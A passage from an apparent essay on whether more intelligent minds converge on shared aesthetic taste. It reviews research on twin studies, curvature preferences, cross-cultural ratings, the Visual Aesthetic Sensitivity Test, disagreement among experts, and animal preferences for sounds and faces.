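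In the reanalysis, private taste, meaning stable differences between people, accounted for 69% of the total variance in ratings of abstract images, 44% for faces and 35% for scenes. People agreed more about scenes than about faces, the reverse of what Vessel and colleagues found, perhaps because the two teams used different pictures. Both teams found the least agreement about human-made or abstract images.

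In twin studies, the variation that genes and family don't explain includes chance and measurement error as well as experience. Heritability can also change with the population and its surroundings. Bignardi and colleagues limited measurement error by averaging repeated ratings and excluding people who rated too inconsistently.

Identical twins have minds about as alike in design as two minds can be, and most of them grow up together, yet their aesthetic ratings agree only modestly more than those of strangers. Individual taste seems to depend on details of experience that a similar brain and home do not determine. Greater intelligence would not give two minds the same experiences, so it is unclear why it should remove this kind of disagreement. Researchers are still discussing how genes, learning and social values combine, for instance in *Balance and Mechanisms of Shared and Individual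 Aesthetic Values* (2025), a short article in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: Human Perception and Performance*.

### Curves and corners

Common taste may be easier to find in simple shapes, because they carry fewer personal associations. In many experiments, people prefer rounded objects to sharp-angled ones. In *Preference for Curved Contours Across Cultures*, Gómez-Puerto, Rosselló and colleagues tested this preference with psychology students in Mallorca, indigenous Chontal people in small towns in Oaxaca, Mexico, and residents of Bawku in northern Ghana.

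Participants saw a curved and an angular version of an everyday object for 80 milliseconds and pressed a key to select one. The chosen picture then reappeared at twice its size, as if it had come closer. This made the task easy to understand without words such as "like" or "prefer", which translate badly. People selected the curved version 59% of the time in Spain, 55% in Mexico and 58% in Ghana, all significantly above the 50% expected by chance.

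After exclusions, Gómez-Puerto and colleagues analysed data from only 19 people in Spain, 19 in Mexico and 10 in Ghana. Many participants outside Spain had little experience with computers, and the team discarded 28% of the responses from Ghana compared with 7% of those from Spain. They found no significant difference between the countries, but a study of this size could easily have missed one. About one participant in six chose the angular version more often than the curved one.

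*How Universal Is Preference for Visual Curvature?* (Chuquichambi, Vartanian and colleagues, 2022) combined 61 studies in which people rated items or said whether they liked them. On average, curved items scored 0.39 standard deviations higher than angular ones. If ratings are normally distributed, a random rating of a curved item would exceed a random rating of an angular one about 61% of the time. The effect was 0.75 standard deviations when viewing time was limited and 0.32 when it was not. It disappeared for rooms, buildings and other spatial designs, and among experts in architecture, design and art. Chuquichambi and colleagues call the preference reliable but not universal.

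One explanation for the preference for curves is that sharp edges signal danger. A brain-scanning study found more activity in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, when people looked at angular objects, but another study found no such difference for rooms. If this explanation is right, the preference comes from having a body that can be cut, and a system that handles only data would not have this reason to prefer curves, however capable it was.

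### Ten countries, five kinds of stimulus

Lee, Van Geert and colleagues (2025), in *Visual and Auditory Aesthetic Preferences Across Cultures*, collected 401,403 ratings from 4,835 people in 10 countries. Instead of choosing pictures, they let a computer generate rectangles, curved lines, pairs of colours and pairs of musical notes at random, each defined by two numbers. They then compared the countries in two ways. For colours, they asked whether two countries liked the same combinations, and also whether they liked the same distance between two colours on the colour wheel, whichever colours those were. The average correlations between countries were as follows:

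| What people rated | Agreement on particular items | Agreement on the relation between their two parts |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Curved lines | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Pairs of colours | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Two notes played together | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Two notes in sequence | 0.25 | 0.38 |

Among rectangles, the square was the overall favourite, and people preferred wide rectangles to tall ones of the same proportions. The golden ratio of about 1.618 to 1, which writers on art have long recommended, was not especially popular in any country. An earlier study that Gómez-Puerto and colleagues cite found that British and Chinese participants favoured both squares and rectangles close to that ratio. South Koreans in the new study also liked ratios near 4:3 and 3:2, which are common in screens and picture frames, so familiarity may explain some preferences for proportion.

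People nearly everywhere liked bluish colours and disliked dark sandy ones. Only people in the United States and France seemed to favour complementary colours, which lie opposite each other on the colour wheel and which textbooks call harmonious. Straight lines were a favourite in Japan but came last in France.

These high correlations are between country averages, which can match closely even when people within each country disagree. Lee and colleagues also found that ratings within a country tended to be unreliable where countries agreed little. The low figures for melody may therefore reflect noisy judgments or differences between individuals rather than between national traditions.

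Squares and symmetrical curves can be described briefly and are easy to process, so preferences for them fit the theories in which learning produces taste. Of the preferences in these studies, these are the best candidates for ones that another kind of mind might share, although a liking for squares is a very small part of human taste.

### Whose pictures and whose judges

As with rhythm, online surveys probably overstate agreement between cultures. Participants in the ten-country study had to live in the country where they were born, but all of them used the internet, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that global media influence such people. They recommend repeating the work in small-scale societies. They also could not fully control the colours on participants' screens.

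Imported images cause a different problem because they make both agreement and disagreement hard to interpret. The pairs of objects shown in Oaxaca and Bawku came from a set made for earlier laboratory experiments. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Berlyne compared how Indians and Canadians responded to Western paintings. Two groups may disagree about such pictures only because one of them lacks the background to understand them. They may also agree because they are responding to something as basic as brightness, and might still disagree about the art that each group makes and cares about.

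In 1965 Irvin Child and Leon Siroto compared how Americans and the BaKwele of central Africa judged masks rather than Western art. Gómez-Puerto and colleagues group this with other studies that looked for agreement between experts from different cultures. Such agreement is hard to interpret as common human taste, because an American who knows African art may have learned its makers' standards from books and museums, and experts are a small minority in any culture.

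People can also agree on some aspects of visual taste and differ on others. Gómez-Puerto and colleagues distinguish between the features people notice, how much of each feature they prefer, the meanings they give those features and the subjects they depict. In one study they cite, Americans and Nigerians represented forms in similar ways, and regularity affected both groups' judgments, but Americans preferred regular forms while Nigerians tended to prefer irregular ones.

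### The average as a target

Researchers usually test whether a machine has human taste by comparing its ratings with average human ratings, including when the machine is a network that never learned from such ratings. The average is a better target when it describes more people's tastes.

Suppose two people each choose between the same two pictures. If tastes follow a normal distribution and nobody makes errors, the chance that they choose the same picture is

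½ + arcsin(ρ) / π

where ρ is the correlation between their settled tastes, which equals the shared proportion. In the Vienna results this was 0.26 for abstract paintings and 0.64 for faces. Two people would therefore choose the same painting about 58% of the time and the same face about 72% of the time, compared with 50% if they had nothing in common.

A machine with exactly the average taste would agree with people more often than they agree with one another, although hardly anyone has that taste. Its correlation with each person would be the square root of the shared proportion, so it would make the same choice as a given person about 67% of the time for paintings and nearly 80% for faces. If it chose the more popular of two abstract paintings for everyone, a third of people would have preferred the other one.

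For abstract art, then, "human aesthetic judgment" is a poor standard for measuring convergence. A machine with strong preferences could differ widely from the average person, yet no more than people differ from one another. A fairer test is whether its choices fall within the human range. With faces, researchers could use this test to distinguish fairly easily between a mind that shares human taste and one that chooses at random. With abstract paintings, they would have to distinguish 58% agreement from 50%, which would take several hundred choices.

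## Tests of whether abler and more expert people agree more

If intelligence leads minds towards the same taste, people who score high on intelligence tests should agree with each other about beauty more than people who score low. Hume expected similar agreement among practised critics. Psychologists have tested both ideas by giving people tests of "good taste" and by comparing experts with lay people.

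### A general factor of taste

In 1940 the psychologist Hans Eysenck proposed that people have a general ability to appreciate beauty, which he called T. He modelled it on *g*, the general factor that psychologists use to explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Eysenck asked people to rank portraits, statues, vases, clocks and many other things by how much they liked them, then compared each person's rankings with the average. The people who agreed most with the average for one kind of thing also agreed most with it for the others (Myszkowski, 2014).

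Eysenck thought that beauty was objective and that averaged judgments or expert opinion could reveal it, but he did not think that intelligence helped people see it. *A new conception of visual aesthetic sensitivity* (Corradi, Chuquichambi and colleagues, 2020) quotes his claims that the ability to see it, which he called T, is independent of intelligence and personality, presumably has a genetic basis, and does not depend on teaching. His contemporary Irving Child held nearly the opposite view, that good judges of art had practised, had accepted the standards of their local tradition, and had actively inquiring minds.

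Agreement with the average can also have a duller cause. In the notation used earlier for shared taste (*S*), private taste (*P*) and error (*E*), a person's ratings correlate with the underlying average at about

√(*S* / (*S* + *P* + *E*))

Suppose two people both have *S* = 1 and *P* = 1, so their tastes are equally typical. One rates without error (*E* = 0), and their ratings correlate with the average at 0.71. The other is careless (*E* = 2), and their ratings correlate with it at 0.5. The careful person's ratings would be closer to the average for clocks, vases and statues, so that person would seem to have more T. Careful people probably also do better on intelligence tests.

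### The Visual Aesthetic Sensitivity Test

Eysenck and the German artist Karl Otto Götz later developed a test of T, the Visual Aesthetic Sensitivity Test (VAST), which has 50 pairs of abstract designs. The designs in each pair are nearly identical, but one is supposed to be more harmonious and better balanced, while the other has some flaw in its arrangement. Eight painters and graphic artists unanimously chose the same design in every pair, and a person's score is the number of pairs in which they make the same choice as the artists. Researchers have since given the test to AI models.

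People with high scores must agree with one another, because they all agree with the artists. If two people each choose the artists' design with probability *p*, independently of each other, they make the same choice with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If two people each have a probability *p* of choosing the option scored as correct from a pair, and they choose independently, they agree 52% of the time when *p* is 0.6 and 82% when *p* is 0.9. So if intelligence raises scores, abler people agree more, at least about these designs.

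Intelligence seems to raise scores somewhat. Among 722 schoolchildren aged 10 to 15, it accounted for about 10% of the variance, a correlation of about 0.32. At that correlation, a child of above-average intelligence has roughly a 60% chance of an above-average score. Correcting for the test's reliability, which was 0.70 in this group, increases the share of variance to about 14%. Corradi and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis of intelligence and visual taste tests by Nils Myszkowski, Pınar Çelik and Martin Storme, along with several individual studies, as evidence that intelligence, creativity and some personality traits help to explain VAST scores. Eysenck therefore seems to have been wrong that T is independent of intelligence, though most of the variation in scores has other causes.

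However, the instructions ask people which design "has been better designed", not which one they like. An intelligent person who prefers the flawed design can still work out which answer the artists would give. The link with intelligence is therefore better evidence for convergence of knowledge than of taste.

### What the answer key measures

The VAST defines good taste as agreement with artists, so it can't show that the artists have good taste. Corradi and colleagues reject the idea of objective beauty on which Eysenck relied. They point out that experts once ignored or rejected some works now considered masterpieces and admired many others that are now forgotten, so it is unclear which experts should supply the answers. In their view, the test measures only how well people can tell designs apart according to one idea of harmony.

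The artists' unanimity is some evidence that they were responding to something in the designs, because eight people guessing independently would all agree on only about one pair in 128. But expert panels don't always reach their verdicts independently. In *Assessment of aesthetic quality of artworks by expert observers*, Hekkert and van Wieringen had groups of four to six professionals discuss works by young artists and agree on their quality. The group's judgment often matched the original opinion of just one member. A key of only unanimous verdicts also leaves out every case where experts disagree, so it cannot show how often they would agree about art in general.

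Some people may score badly because they don't want to follow a norm. *Make it Special!* (2021) reports that people with a stronger need to be unique tend to score lower on a revised version of the test. An original artist might score badly for the same reason.

One reply is that the VAST measures more than a convention taught in art schools. Training did not raise fine arts students' scores on the test, children's scores rose until about the age of 14 and then levelled off, and the same pairs were easy or hard in different countries. These results count against the idea that people pass by learning a local rule. But they fit equally well with the idea that the test measures how well people notice an irregularity, which they can do without finding the regular version more beautiful.

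Defenders of the test can also accept that "good taste" means only judging as most people or most experts do. Research can then test whether this ability helps explain other things. Myszkowski and Storme take roughly this position, and have shortened the test to 25 items that give more consistent results. The definition is harmless as long as nobody treats a high score as a sign of insight into beauty.

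### How strongly a feature sways a person

Corradi and colleagues propose to abandon the answer key. They define aesthetic sensitivity as the extent to which a feature, such as symmetry, affects how much someone likes a thing. In its simplest form,

liking = *a* + *b* × (amount of the feature) + error

where *a* is the person's general level of liking and *b* is the person's sensitivity. Someone with a *b* of 0 doesn't care about symmetry, and someone with a negative *b* prefers asymmetry. Neither of them is wrong.

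In the first of two experiments, 116 students in Mallorca rated abstract patterns from 1 to 7. On average they preferred curved, symmetrical, complex and balanced patterns, but individuals varied widely. Symmetry added an average of 1.88 points to a pattern's rating, but individual effects ranged from −1.36 to 4.07. For balance, the average was 0.69 and the range was −3.43 to 5.11. More than a quarter of the students preferred the less balanced patterns, although balance is one of the qualities that supposedly make a VAST design better.

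Corradi and colleagues found at most weak correlations between people's sensitivities to different features. The highest, 0.24 between complexity and symmetry, disappeared in the second experiment. Only the correlation between complexity and curvature, 0.23, appeared in both experiments. If there were a general factor of taste, one might expect people who respond strongly to one feature to respond strongly to the others as well.

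The students in the first experiment also took a shortened version of Raven's matrices, an intelligence test based on completing visual patterns. Their scores did not predict sensitivity to any of the four features. A weak link remains possible, because a sample of 116 is probably too small to detect a correlation much below 0.25 and university students vary less in intelligence than the general population. The analysis also tests only whether abler people are more strongly swayed by symmetry on average, not whether their sensitivities are closer together. Abler people could have the same average taste as everyone else but agree with one another either more or less than other people do.

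Myszkowski and colleagues criticised the new definition in a commentary. Nadal, Corradi and colleagues (2020) answered in *Reply to Myszkowski et al. (2020)* that the criticisms came mostly from factual errors. The two definitions concern different things, and the new one is closer to how taste influences choices. So far, the evidence that intelligence matters comes from a test with right answers, and the link has not appeared when people rate what they like.

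### What experts like

Expertise has a clearer effect on liking than intelligence does. *Effects of tattoos on the aesthetic appreciation of human stimuli* summarises earlier findings that experts prefer more complex art and find asymmetry more beautiful than other people do. In Corradi and colleagues' experiments, students who knew more about art or were more interested in it were sometimes less influenced by curves, symmetry or balance. But the affected feature varied between experiments, and few of the students knew much about art.

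Abstract art divides experts from lay people most clearly. In *Art expertise in construing meaning of representational and abstract artworks*, Bimler, Snellock and Paramei (2019) asked 30 art students and 33 psychology students to rate 24 paintings from 1900 to 1935, half of them abstract. The art students found the abstract paintings more beautiful and interesting than the psychology students did, and distinguished less between abstract and representational works. Bimler and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers removed colour or fine detail from post-impressionist paintings. Viewers liked the altered versions less, but the drop was smaller among viewers with more expertise.

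In other cases, experts give higher ratings overall than novices. In *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings*, experts rated portraits and abstract works 4.3 for beauty and 4.1 for liking on average, while novices rated them 3.8 and 3.6. But in an experiment with pictures made by amateurs and design students, people who called themselves artists or designers gave some of the lowest ratings.

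These differences may not all come from training, because people who already enjoy abstract art are more likely to study it. The experts also mostly studied Western art. In *The role of expertise and culture in visual art appreciation*, Darda and Cross (2022) addressed this second limitation by testing Indian and Western experts and novices on paintings and dance from both cultures. They cite earlier evidence that people generally prefer representational art and art from their own culture, and that expertise changes both preferences.

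If training causes the change, a machine that learned as much about art as a curator might also move away from average human taste.

### Whether experts agree with one another

There is little evidence that experts who move away from lay taste converge on a taste of their own. Hekkert and Van Wieringen (1996), in *Beauty in the Eye of Expert and Nonexpert Beholders*, had professional experts and interested lay people rate slides of works by young artists. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts agreed with one another about quality at 0.22 and the lay people at 0.16. The two groups did not agree with each other about quality at all.

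The experts did share a criterion, though, which was originality. Their ratings of originality and quality correlated at 0.88, compared with 0.40 for lay people. But their agreement about which works were original was only 0.17, so the shared criterion did little to make them agree about quality. Agreement might be greater for a set that mixed masterpieces with bad paintings, since works by young artists probably differ less in quality.

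*Warm, lively, rough?* tested Hume's idea with 50 art history students and 50 psychology students, who rated abstract works by Kandinsky, Miró and Fritz Winter twice. The art history students did not consistently agree more than the psychology students. Private taste accounted for 81% of the stable differences in liking among the art history students and 91% among the psychology students. This suggests slightly more agreement among the experts, but there were only three whole artworks, and the figure for a second group of lay people was 85%. The art history students agreed less than the psychology students on whether the works seemed passive or active. The researchers had no adequate way to test the differences for significance.

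In *The effect of expertise on the creation and evaluation of visual compositions*, Mutter and Hübner (2024) found less agreement among experts. They gave people seven black discs to arrange on a white square. In one contest, 89 people tried to make the most beautiful picture, and in another, 55 tried to make the most creative one. Raters with different amounts of experience in art and design then judged how beautiful the pictures were.

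Mutter and Hübner's coefficients appear to measure the reliability of each group's mean ratings, which depends on the size of the group. If *R* is the reliability and *n* the number of raters, the average correlation between two raters is about

*R* / (*n* − (*n* − 1)*R*)

The table applies this formula to their results.

| Raters' own account of their experience | Beauty contest: reliability | Beauty contest: two raters | Creativity contest: reliability | Creativity contest: two raters |
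|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.80 (15 raters) | 0.21 | 0.80 (16 raters) | 0.20 |
| Very little | 0.84 (14 raters) | 0.28 | 0.79 (13 raters) | 0.23 |
| Quite some | 0.71 (8 raters) | 0.24 | 0.52 (9 raters) | 0.11 |
| Artist, designer or similar | 0.69 (17 raters) | 0.12 | 0.04 (12 raters) | 0.00 |

In both contests, the artists and designers agreed with one another least. In the second, their ratings of beauty were unrelated to one another and to the novices' ratings. Mutter and Hübner suggest that these raters became more analytical because they also had to judge creativity. The groups were small, most of the raters were students, and they assessed their own expertise, so a repeat of the study could easily produce different exact figures. But the results contain no evidence that expertise brings agreement.

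Expertise did not help people predict popular taste either. Artists and designers made 40% of the entries in the beauty contest, but only one of the five winning pictures. All five winners had the discs lined up by size.

Liking a style doesn't seem to make people agree more either. Bruder and colleagues found that pop fans' ratings of pop singing correlated at 0.39 with other people's average, compared with 0.38 for people who disliked pop, though the second group had only four people. The next kind of evidence, from animals, similarly shows that musicians agree with other species no more than anyone else does.

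Together, the studies suggest that training changes what people like without making their tastes more alike, and it may make them less alike. Experts probably don't disagree just because they are careless. *Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images* cites research in which experts were far more consistent than lay people when they judged the complexity of the same artworks on two occasions. It also describes an experiment in which sponsorship made lay people judge paintings more favourably but influenced experts less. These experts had some of the practice and freedom from prejudice that Hume asked of critics, and they seem to have become more consistent in their own judgments without agreeing more with one another.

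## Choice experiments with animals

Unlike musicians and art students, animals have not been taught what people admire, and most have heard little human music, so any preference they share with humans must have another source. Charles Darwin, thinking mainly of the colours of birds, believed that some animals "have nearly the same taste for the beautiful as we have". Animals also differ in intelligence far more than people do. If greater intelligence brought taste closer to that of humans, monkeys and parrots should share more preferences with people than frogs and crickets do.

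### Why animals have preferences

Darwin argued that females choose mates partly for their beauty, and that their choices produced the elaborate ornaments of many male animals. Biologists now accept that animals choose mates, but disagree about where the preferences come from.

One explanation is sensory bias, a preference built into a sensory system before any signal evolves to exploit it. *Pre-existing visual preference for white dot patterns in estrildid finches* describes a group of fish whose females look for yellow worms to eat. Males of some species have a yellow band on the tail, which attracts the females. To test for such a bias, biologists check whether related species that lack the ornament still have the preference.

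The biologist Michael Ryan found another likely case in the túngara frog of Panama. A male can call with a simple whine or add short "chucks" to it, and females choose the more complex call about 84% of the time. According to UT Austin's *Which Mating Call to Choose?*, frog-eating bats and blood-sucking flies also prefer the complex call. Because they are looking for food rather than mates, the chucks may simply make a call easier to notice or locate.

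The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed that a preference can be arbitrary and evolve together with the trait. The ornithologist Richard Prum, in *Coevolutionary aesthetics in human and biotic artworlds*, traces this idea back to Darwin. Suppose some females prefer longer tails than others do. They tend to mate with long-tailed males, and their offspring tend to inherit genes for both the long tail and the preference. In the standard model, if the preference has no cost of its own,

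change in average preference = (*B* / *G*) × change in average ornament

where *G* is the genetic variance of the ornament and *B* is the genetic covariance between ornament and preference. If *B* is a fifth of *G*, every 10 millimetres added to the average tail adds 2 millimetres to the average length that females prefer. Nothing in the equation depends on what the ornament looks like, so two isolated populations could come to prefer quite different ones.

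Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought that traits become attractive because they are reliable signs of vigour. Davis and Arnocky (2022), in *Darwin Versus Wallace*, report that most evolutionary psychologists agree with Wallace, although the evidence linking attractive traits to supposed markers of quality is mixed.

All three explanations could be true of one species, since a preference that begins as a sensory bias might later grow by Fisher's process. But they have different implications for whether other minds would share the preference. Arbitrary preferences should be peculiar to a species, and a preference for signs of vigour is useful mainly to an animal choosing that kind of mate. Only sensory bias gives much reason to expect an outsider, such as a human listener, to share a frog's preference.

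### People listening to mating calls

James, Woolley and colleagues (2026), in *Humans share acoustic preferences with other animals*, tested whether people prefer the same sounds as other animals. They collected 110 pairs of sounds from 16 species: seven frogs and toads, four songbirds, three insects and two mammals (the singing mouse and the gelada, a monkey). Earlier experiments had established which sound in each pair the animals preferred, with preference strengths from 55% to 93%. In an online game, 4,196 people from around the world heard the pairs and chose the sound they "liked more", making 48,567 choices.

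Across all pairs, people chose the animals' favourite 54.0% of the time, a result of borderline statistical significance (P = 0.05). Agreement was 56.4% for pairs where the animals preferred one sound by at least 2 to 1, and 59.5% where the ratio was at least 3 to 1. People also answered 51 milliseconds faster on average when they agreed with the animals.

These figures are low partly because people were inconsistent. When the same pair came up twice, they made the same choice only 63% of the time, as expected if they chose their preferred sound about 75% of the time. Even a person who shared the animals' preference on every pair would therefore choose the animals' favourite only about 75% of the time. The observed 56.4% is about a quarter of the way from chance (50%) to that maximum, so people share some, but not most, of the animals' taste.

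Agreement depended on how the two sounds differed. The table covers the pairs where the animals had at least a 2 to 1 preference.

| Difference between the two sounds | Did people agree with the animals? |
|---|---|
| With or without added trills, clicks or chucks | Yes, both preferred the additions |
| Higher or lower frequency (frog calls) | Yes, both preferred the lower |
| Older "chirp" or recently evolved "purr" (crickets) | Yes, both preferred the chirp |
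| Natural differences between individuals | Possibly (P = 0.08) |
| Rate, or pattern of changes in loudness | No significant agreement |
| Social setting of the song, or a cut nerve in the singer | No significant agreement |
| Song learned from a tutor or sung by an untutored male (zebra finches) | No, people preferred the untutored song |

The zebra finch result is the most informative disagreement. A young male normally learns his song from an adult, and finches prefer the songs of males who had a tutor. That preference may depend on knowing how a finch ought to sing, or on treating a well-learned song as a sign of a good mate. Human listeners don't have that knowledge and have no use for such a sign. But a frog's chucks may make its call more striking to anyone who can hear them. This pattern fits sensory bias better than the other explanations, and James and colleagues also consider their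 results consistent with it.

However, no single acoustic feature predicted the choices of both people and animals. Across all the pairs, animals tended to prefer sounds that were shorter or had more energy at high frequencies, and people tended to prefer sounds with a lower pitch. James and colleagues suggest that preferences depend on a combination of cues, which is plausible but doesn't identify the shared bias. All 16 species were also calling to their own kind, which is the case where Deutsch's argument from flowers gives the least reason to expect beauty that humans can share.

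Expertise made no detectable difference to how often people agreed with the animals, whether they were expert musicians (730 people) or were experienced in identifying animals by sound, as birdwatchers are (373 people). Education did not predict agreement either. People who spent more time each day listening to music agreed with the animals slightly more, perhaps because they listened more attentively.

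### Agreement with insects and with mammals

James and colleagues found no significant difference in how much people agreed with insects, frogs, birds and mammals (P = 0.35). If people really agreed equally with all four groups, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 35% of the time. A gelada is far more intelligent than a fruit fly, so if greater intelligence brought animals' preferences closer to human ones, people should have agreed most with the mammals.

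The result suggests that shared features of hearing matter more than intelligence. James told Mogensen, a reporter for *Scientific American*, that every animal that hears must detect vibrations in the air and encode them to decide what to do. Insect ears evolved separately from those of vertebrates, so a shared inherited ear can't explain why people agree with crickets. The cause may be something more general, such as a tendency to prefer whatever stimulates the senses most.

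The test found no significant difference between the groups, but with only two mammals and three insects, it could easily have missed a real one. It also covered only short mating calls, which even a fruit fly can evaluate. A gelada might share human preferences about more complicated things that a fruit fly could not perceive.

The biologist Tamra Mendelson, who took no part in the study, accepts that people and other animals like similar things in some cases, but says that in many cases they don't (interview in Rott, 2026, *Humans and animals find the same sounds 'beautiful'*).

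### Consonance in chicks, monkeys and apes

Experiments on consonance allow a more direct comparison because researchers can play similar chords to any species. They can also raise an animal without music, which is hardly possible with a child. Human infants prefer consonant intervals by two months, but by then they may have heard a lot of music, some of it in the womb.

In *Chicks Like Consonant Music*, Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara tested newly hatched chicks from eggs incubated in acoustic isolation. Chicks become attached to a conspicuous object they see soon after hatching and follow it as if it were their mother. These chicks tended to approach an object associated with consonant music rather than one associated with dissonant music. The researchers suggested that a chick may use consonance to find its mother, because a hen's calls contain harmonics.

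Maldarelli, Dissegna and colleagues (2024), in *Chicks produce consonant, sometimes jazzy, sounds*, measured the interval between the highest and lowest pitch in each of 1,806 calls by young chickens. The most common intervals were close to consonant ones: about 12.1 semitones in distress calls (an octave is 12), 5.0 in calls to companions (a perfect fourth is 5) and 7.2 in food calls (a perfect fifth is 7). The researchers propose that consonance may mark the presence of another living thing. However, a simulation based only on the chicks' vocal range produced nearly the same intervals for two of the three types of call, so much of the pattern could be a by-product of that range. The pitches also occur in succession within a single gliding call, rather than together as in a chord.

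If chicks like consonance because it helps them find their mother, the preference has little to do with intelligence, and more intelligent animals need not share it. Several more intelligent species don't seem to. Josh McDermott and Marc Hauser put cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, in a V-shaped maze with a different sound in each branch. The tamarins spent about 70% of their time with soft noise rather than loud noise, and preferred other tamarins' feeding chirps to their distress screams, so the method could detect preferences. But they spent equal time with consonant and dissonant chords. They also did not avoid the screech of a metal tool on glass, which people in a similar test disliked. *Validation of an Auditory Sensory Reinforcement Paradigm* reports that Campbell's monkeys, an African species, have no preference for consonance either.

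The only positive result from an ape comes from Sakura, a 17-week-old chimpanzee who preferred consonant music, according to Live Science's *Chimps Enjoy a Good Tune, Too*. Her mother had rejected her, and her human carers kept her away from radios, televisions and CD players. Why Evolution Is True's *The harmonious ape* (2009) cautions against drawing conclusions from one chimpanzee, and other researchers have doubted whether her carers could have kept her from hearing any music.

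Orangutans are slightly better studied in this respect. In *Gaze Duration Biases for Colours in Combination with Dissonant and Consonant Sounds* (2015), Mühlenbeck, Liebal and colleagues showed pairs of colours to eight orangutans and 15 people while playing consonant or dissonant notes. The sounds did not affect how long the orangutans or the people looked at each colour, so the test may not have been able to detect a preference for consonance in either species.

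### Consonance in parrots

Parrots are intelligent and, like humans, learn their vocalisations. Wagner, Bowling and Hoeschele (2020), in *Is consonance attractive to budgerigars?*, reasoned that a bird that has to learn from a tutor would benefit from attending to harmonic sounds, and might therefore like consonance. They let 12 budgerigars, small parrots, move between perches that triggered silence or consonant or dissonant piano versions of the melodies that the chicks had heard. The budgerigars showed no preference for either version, or in a second experiment with chords made from budgerigar calls.

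Wagner and colleagues ran a similar test on 20 people, who were free to walk between two halves of a room. The women spent more time with the consonant music, but the men divided their time equally. Since Western men generally say they prefer consonance, an animal's failure to show a preference in this kind of test is weak evidence that it has none.

Small samples and simple habits also make results hard to interpret. *Do Cockatiels Choose Their Favourite Tunes?* (Le Covec, Di Stasi and colleagues, 2024) tested cockatiels, another kind of parrot, which pecked one of two shapes on a screen to hear music. The researchers later swapped the shapes' positions, and then the tunes. Of the four birds that completed the first experiment, two followed the rock and roll to its new shape, one followed the calm music, and the fourth preferred the blue circle regardless of the music. Only two birds completed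 a second experiment, with consonant and dissonant versions of a Renaissance piece. One kept choosing a green cross and the other kept choosing the left side, habits that would have looked like preferences for consonance or dissonance without the swaps.

Newly hatched chicks seem to prefer consonance, while adult monkeys and parrots apparently do not. If intelligence produced the preference, one would expect the reverse. The comparison is rough, because the methods, ages and numbers of animals differed, but it does not support a trend towards human taste among more intelligent species.

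### Tempo, rhythm and silence

An animal that prefers one sound to another may still dislike both. McDermott and Hauser (2007), in *Nonhuman primates prefer slow tempos but dislike music overall*, found that tamarins and marmosets preferred a Russian lullaby on the flute to German techno. They also preferred 60 clicks a minute to 400, so the lullaby's slower tempo may explain their choice. When the monkeys could choose silence instead of music, they did, whereas people in a similar test chose the music.

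*Female Budgerigars Attend Equally to Rhythmic Beat or Repetition* (Haiduk, Bowling and colleagues, 2026) included silence for the same reason. In an earlier experiment, female budgerigars had spent more time with rhythmic sounds and males had spent more time with irregular ones. In the new test, seven females and six males could each land on a perch that played rhythmic budgerigar calls, one that played the same calls with irregular timing, or a silent one. The females tended to prefer the rhythmic calls and the males tended to prefer silence, but the overall result was not statistically significant (P = 0.07). When the researchers combined the two experiments, they estimated an 83% probability that females prefer rhythm and found no consistent preference among males.

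They then tested regularity and repetition separately, though the two usually occur together in human music. A rhythm is regular if its sounds fall on a steady beat, and repetitive if the same pattern keeps returning. A drum solo, for example, can be regular without being repetitive. Twelve female budgerigars could choose between regular calls, repetitive calls and silence. According to the statistical model, the birds spent about 7,400 seconds with the regular calls, 6,700 with the repetitive ones and 3,100 with silence. The difference between the two kinds of call was not significant.

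People behaved differently from budgerigars. In a room where stepping on a mat triggered percussion sounds, 38 people spent more time with regular rhythms than with rhythms that were only repetitive. They spent the most time with rhythms that were both, but not significantly more than with rhythms that were only regular. Haiduk and colleagues suggest that the two species like rhythm for different reasons. A male budgerigar sings and bobs his head to court a female, who may hear either regularity or repetition as a sign of skill. Humans mostly make music in groups and need a beat to stay in time with each other.

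If this is right, both species find rhythmic sounds attractive, but for different reasons that come from their ways of life. They also stop agreeing when an experiment separates the components of rhythm. A machine that neither courts nor sings with others would have neither reason to like rhythm. The explanation remains speculative, since nobody has tested whether males with more rhythmic songs are more successful in courtship, and the female budgerigars, unlike the people, never heard all four kinds of rhythm in one experiment.

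### Chickens and human faces

Evidence about images is scarcer, but one experiment suggests how chickens and humans might come to share a taste through learning. In *Chickens prefer beautiful humans* (2002), Ghirlanda, Jansson and Enquist trained chickens to react to an average woman's face but not to an average man's, or the other way round. When they tested the birds on a range of faces, the chickens' preferences matched the sexual preferences of university students who had judged the same faces. The researchers concluded that human preferences for faces arise from general properties of nervous systems and don't require a special adaptation.

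A likely mechanism is peak shift, which *Endless forms of sexual selection* lists among the possible origins of animal preferences. An animal that learns to respond to one stimulus and ignore a similar one often responds most strongly to an exaggerated version of the first. To see why, put the average man's face at 0 on a scale and the average woman's at 1. Suppose that training creates a tendency to respond to faces near 1 and a weaker tendency to avoid faces near 0:

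response(*x*) = e^(−(*x* − 1)²/2) − ½ e^(−*x*²/2)

The response is greatest when *x* is about 1.3, a face more feminine than the average woman's. This face is slightly less similar to the one the bird learned to respond to, which lowers the response a little, but it is also less similar to the one the bird learned to ignore, which raises the response by more.

Students may have acquired a similar bias by learning to tell men from women in everyday life. The theory requires only a learner that distinguishes categories, and *Endless forms of sexual selection* mentions models in which artificial neural networks develop comparable biases. A liking for exaggerated features is therefore one of the more plausible tastes for a machine to share with people. But which features it likes exaggerated depends on its training, so two learners could follow the same rule and like different faces. The chickens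 had no interest in feminine or masculine faces until they were trained to react to one and not the other, and the opposite training led to the opposite preference.

The experiment is also weak evidence about beauty, because a trained chicken that reacts to a face is presumably looking for a reward and may not find the face attractive.

### What a choice can reveal

A female frog that hops towards a loudspeaker playing a call is acting on her preference, so her choice is better evidence about her goals than a rating would be. Her choice counts as an aesthetic judgment in the experimental sense of the term, but it doesn't follow that she finds the call beautiful the way a person finds a melody beautiful.

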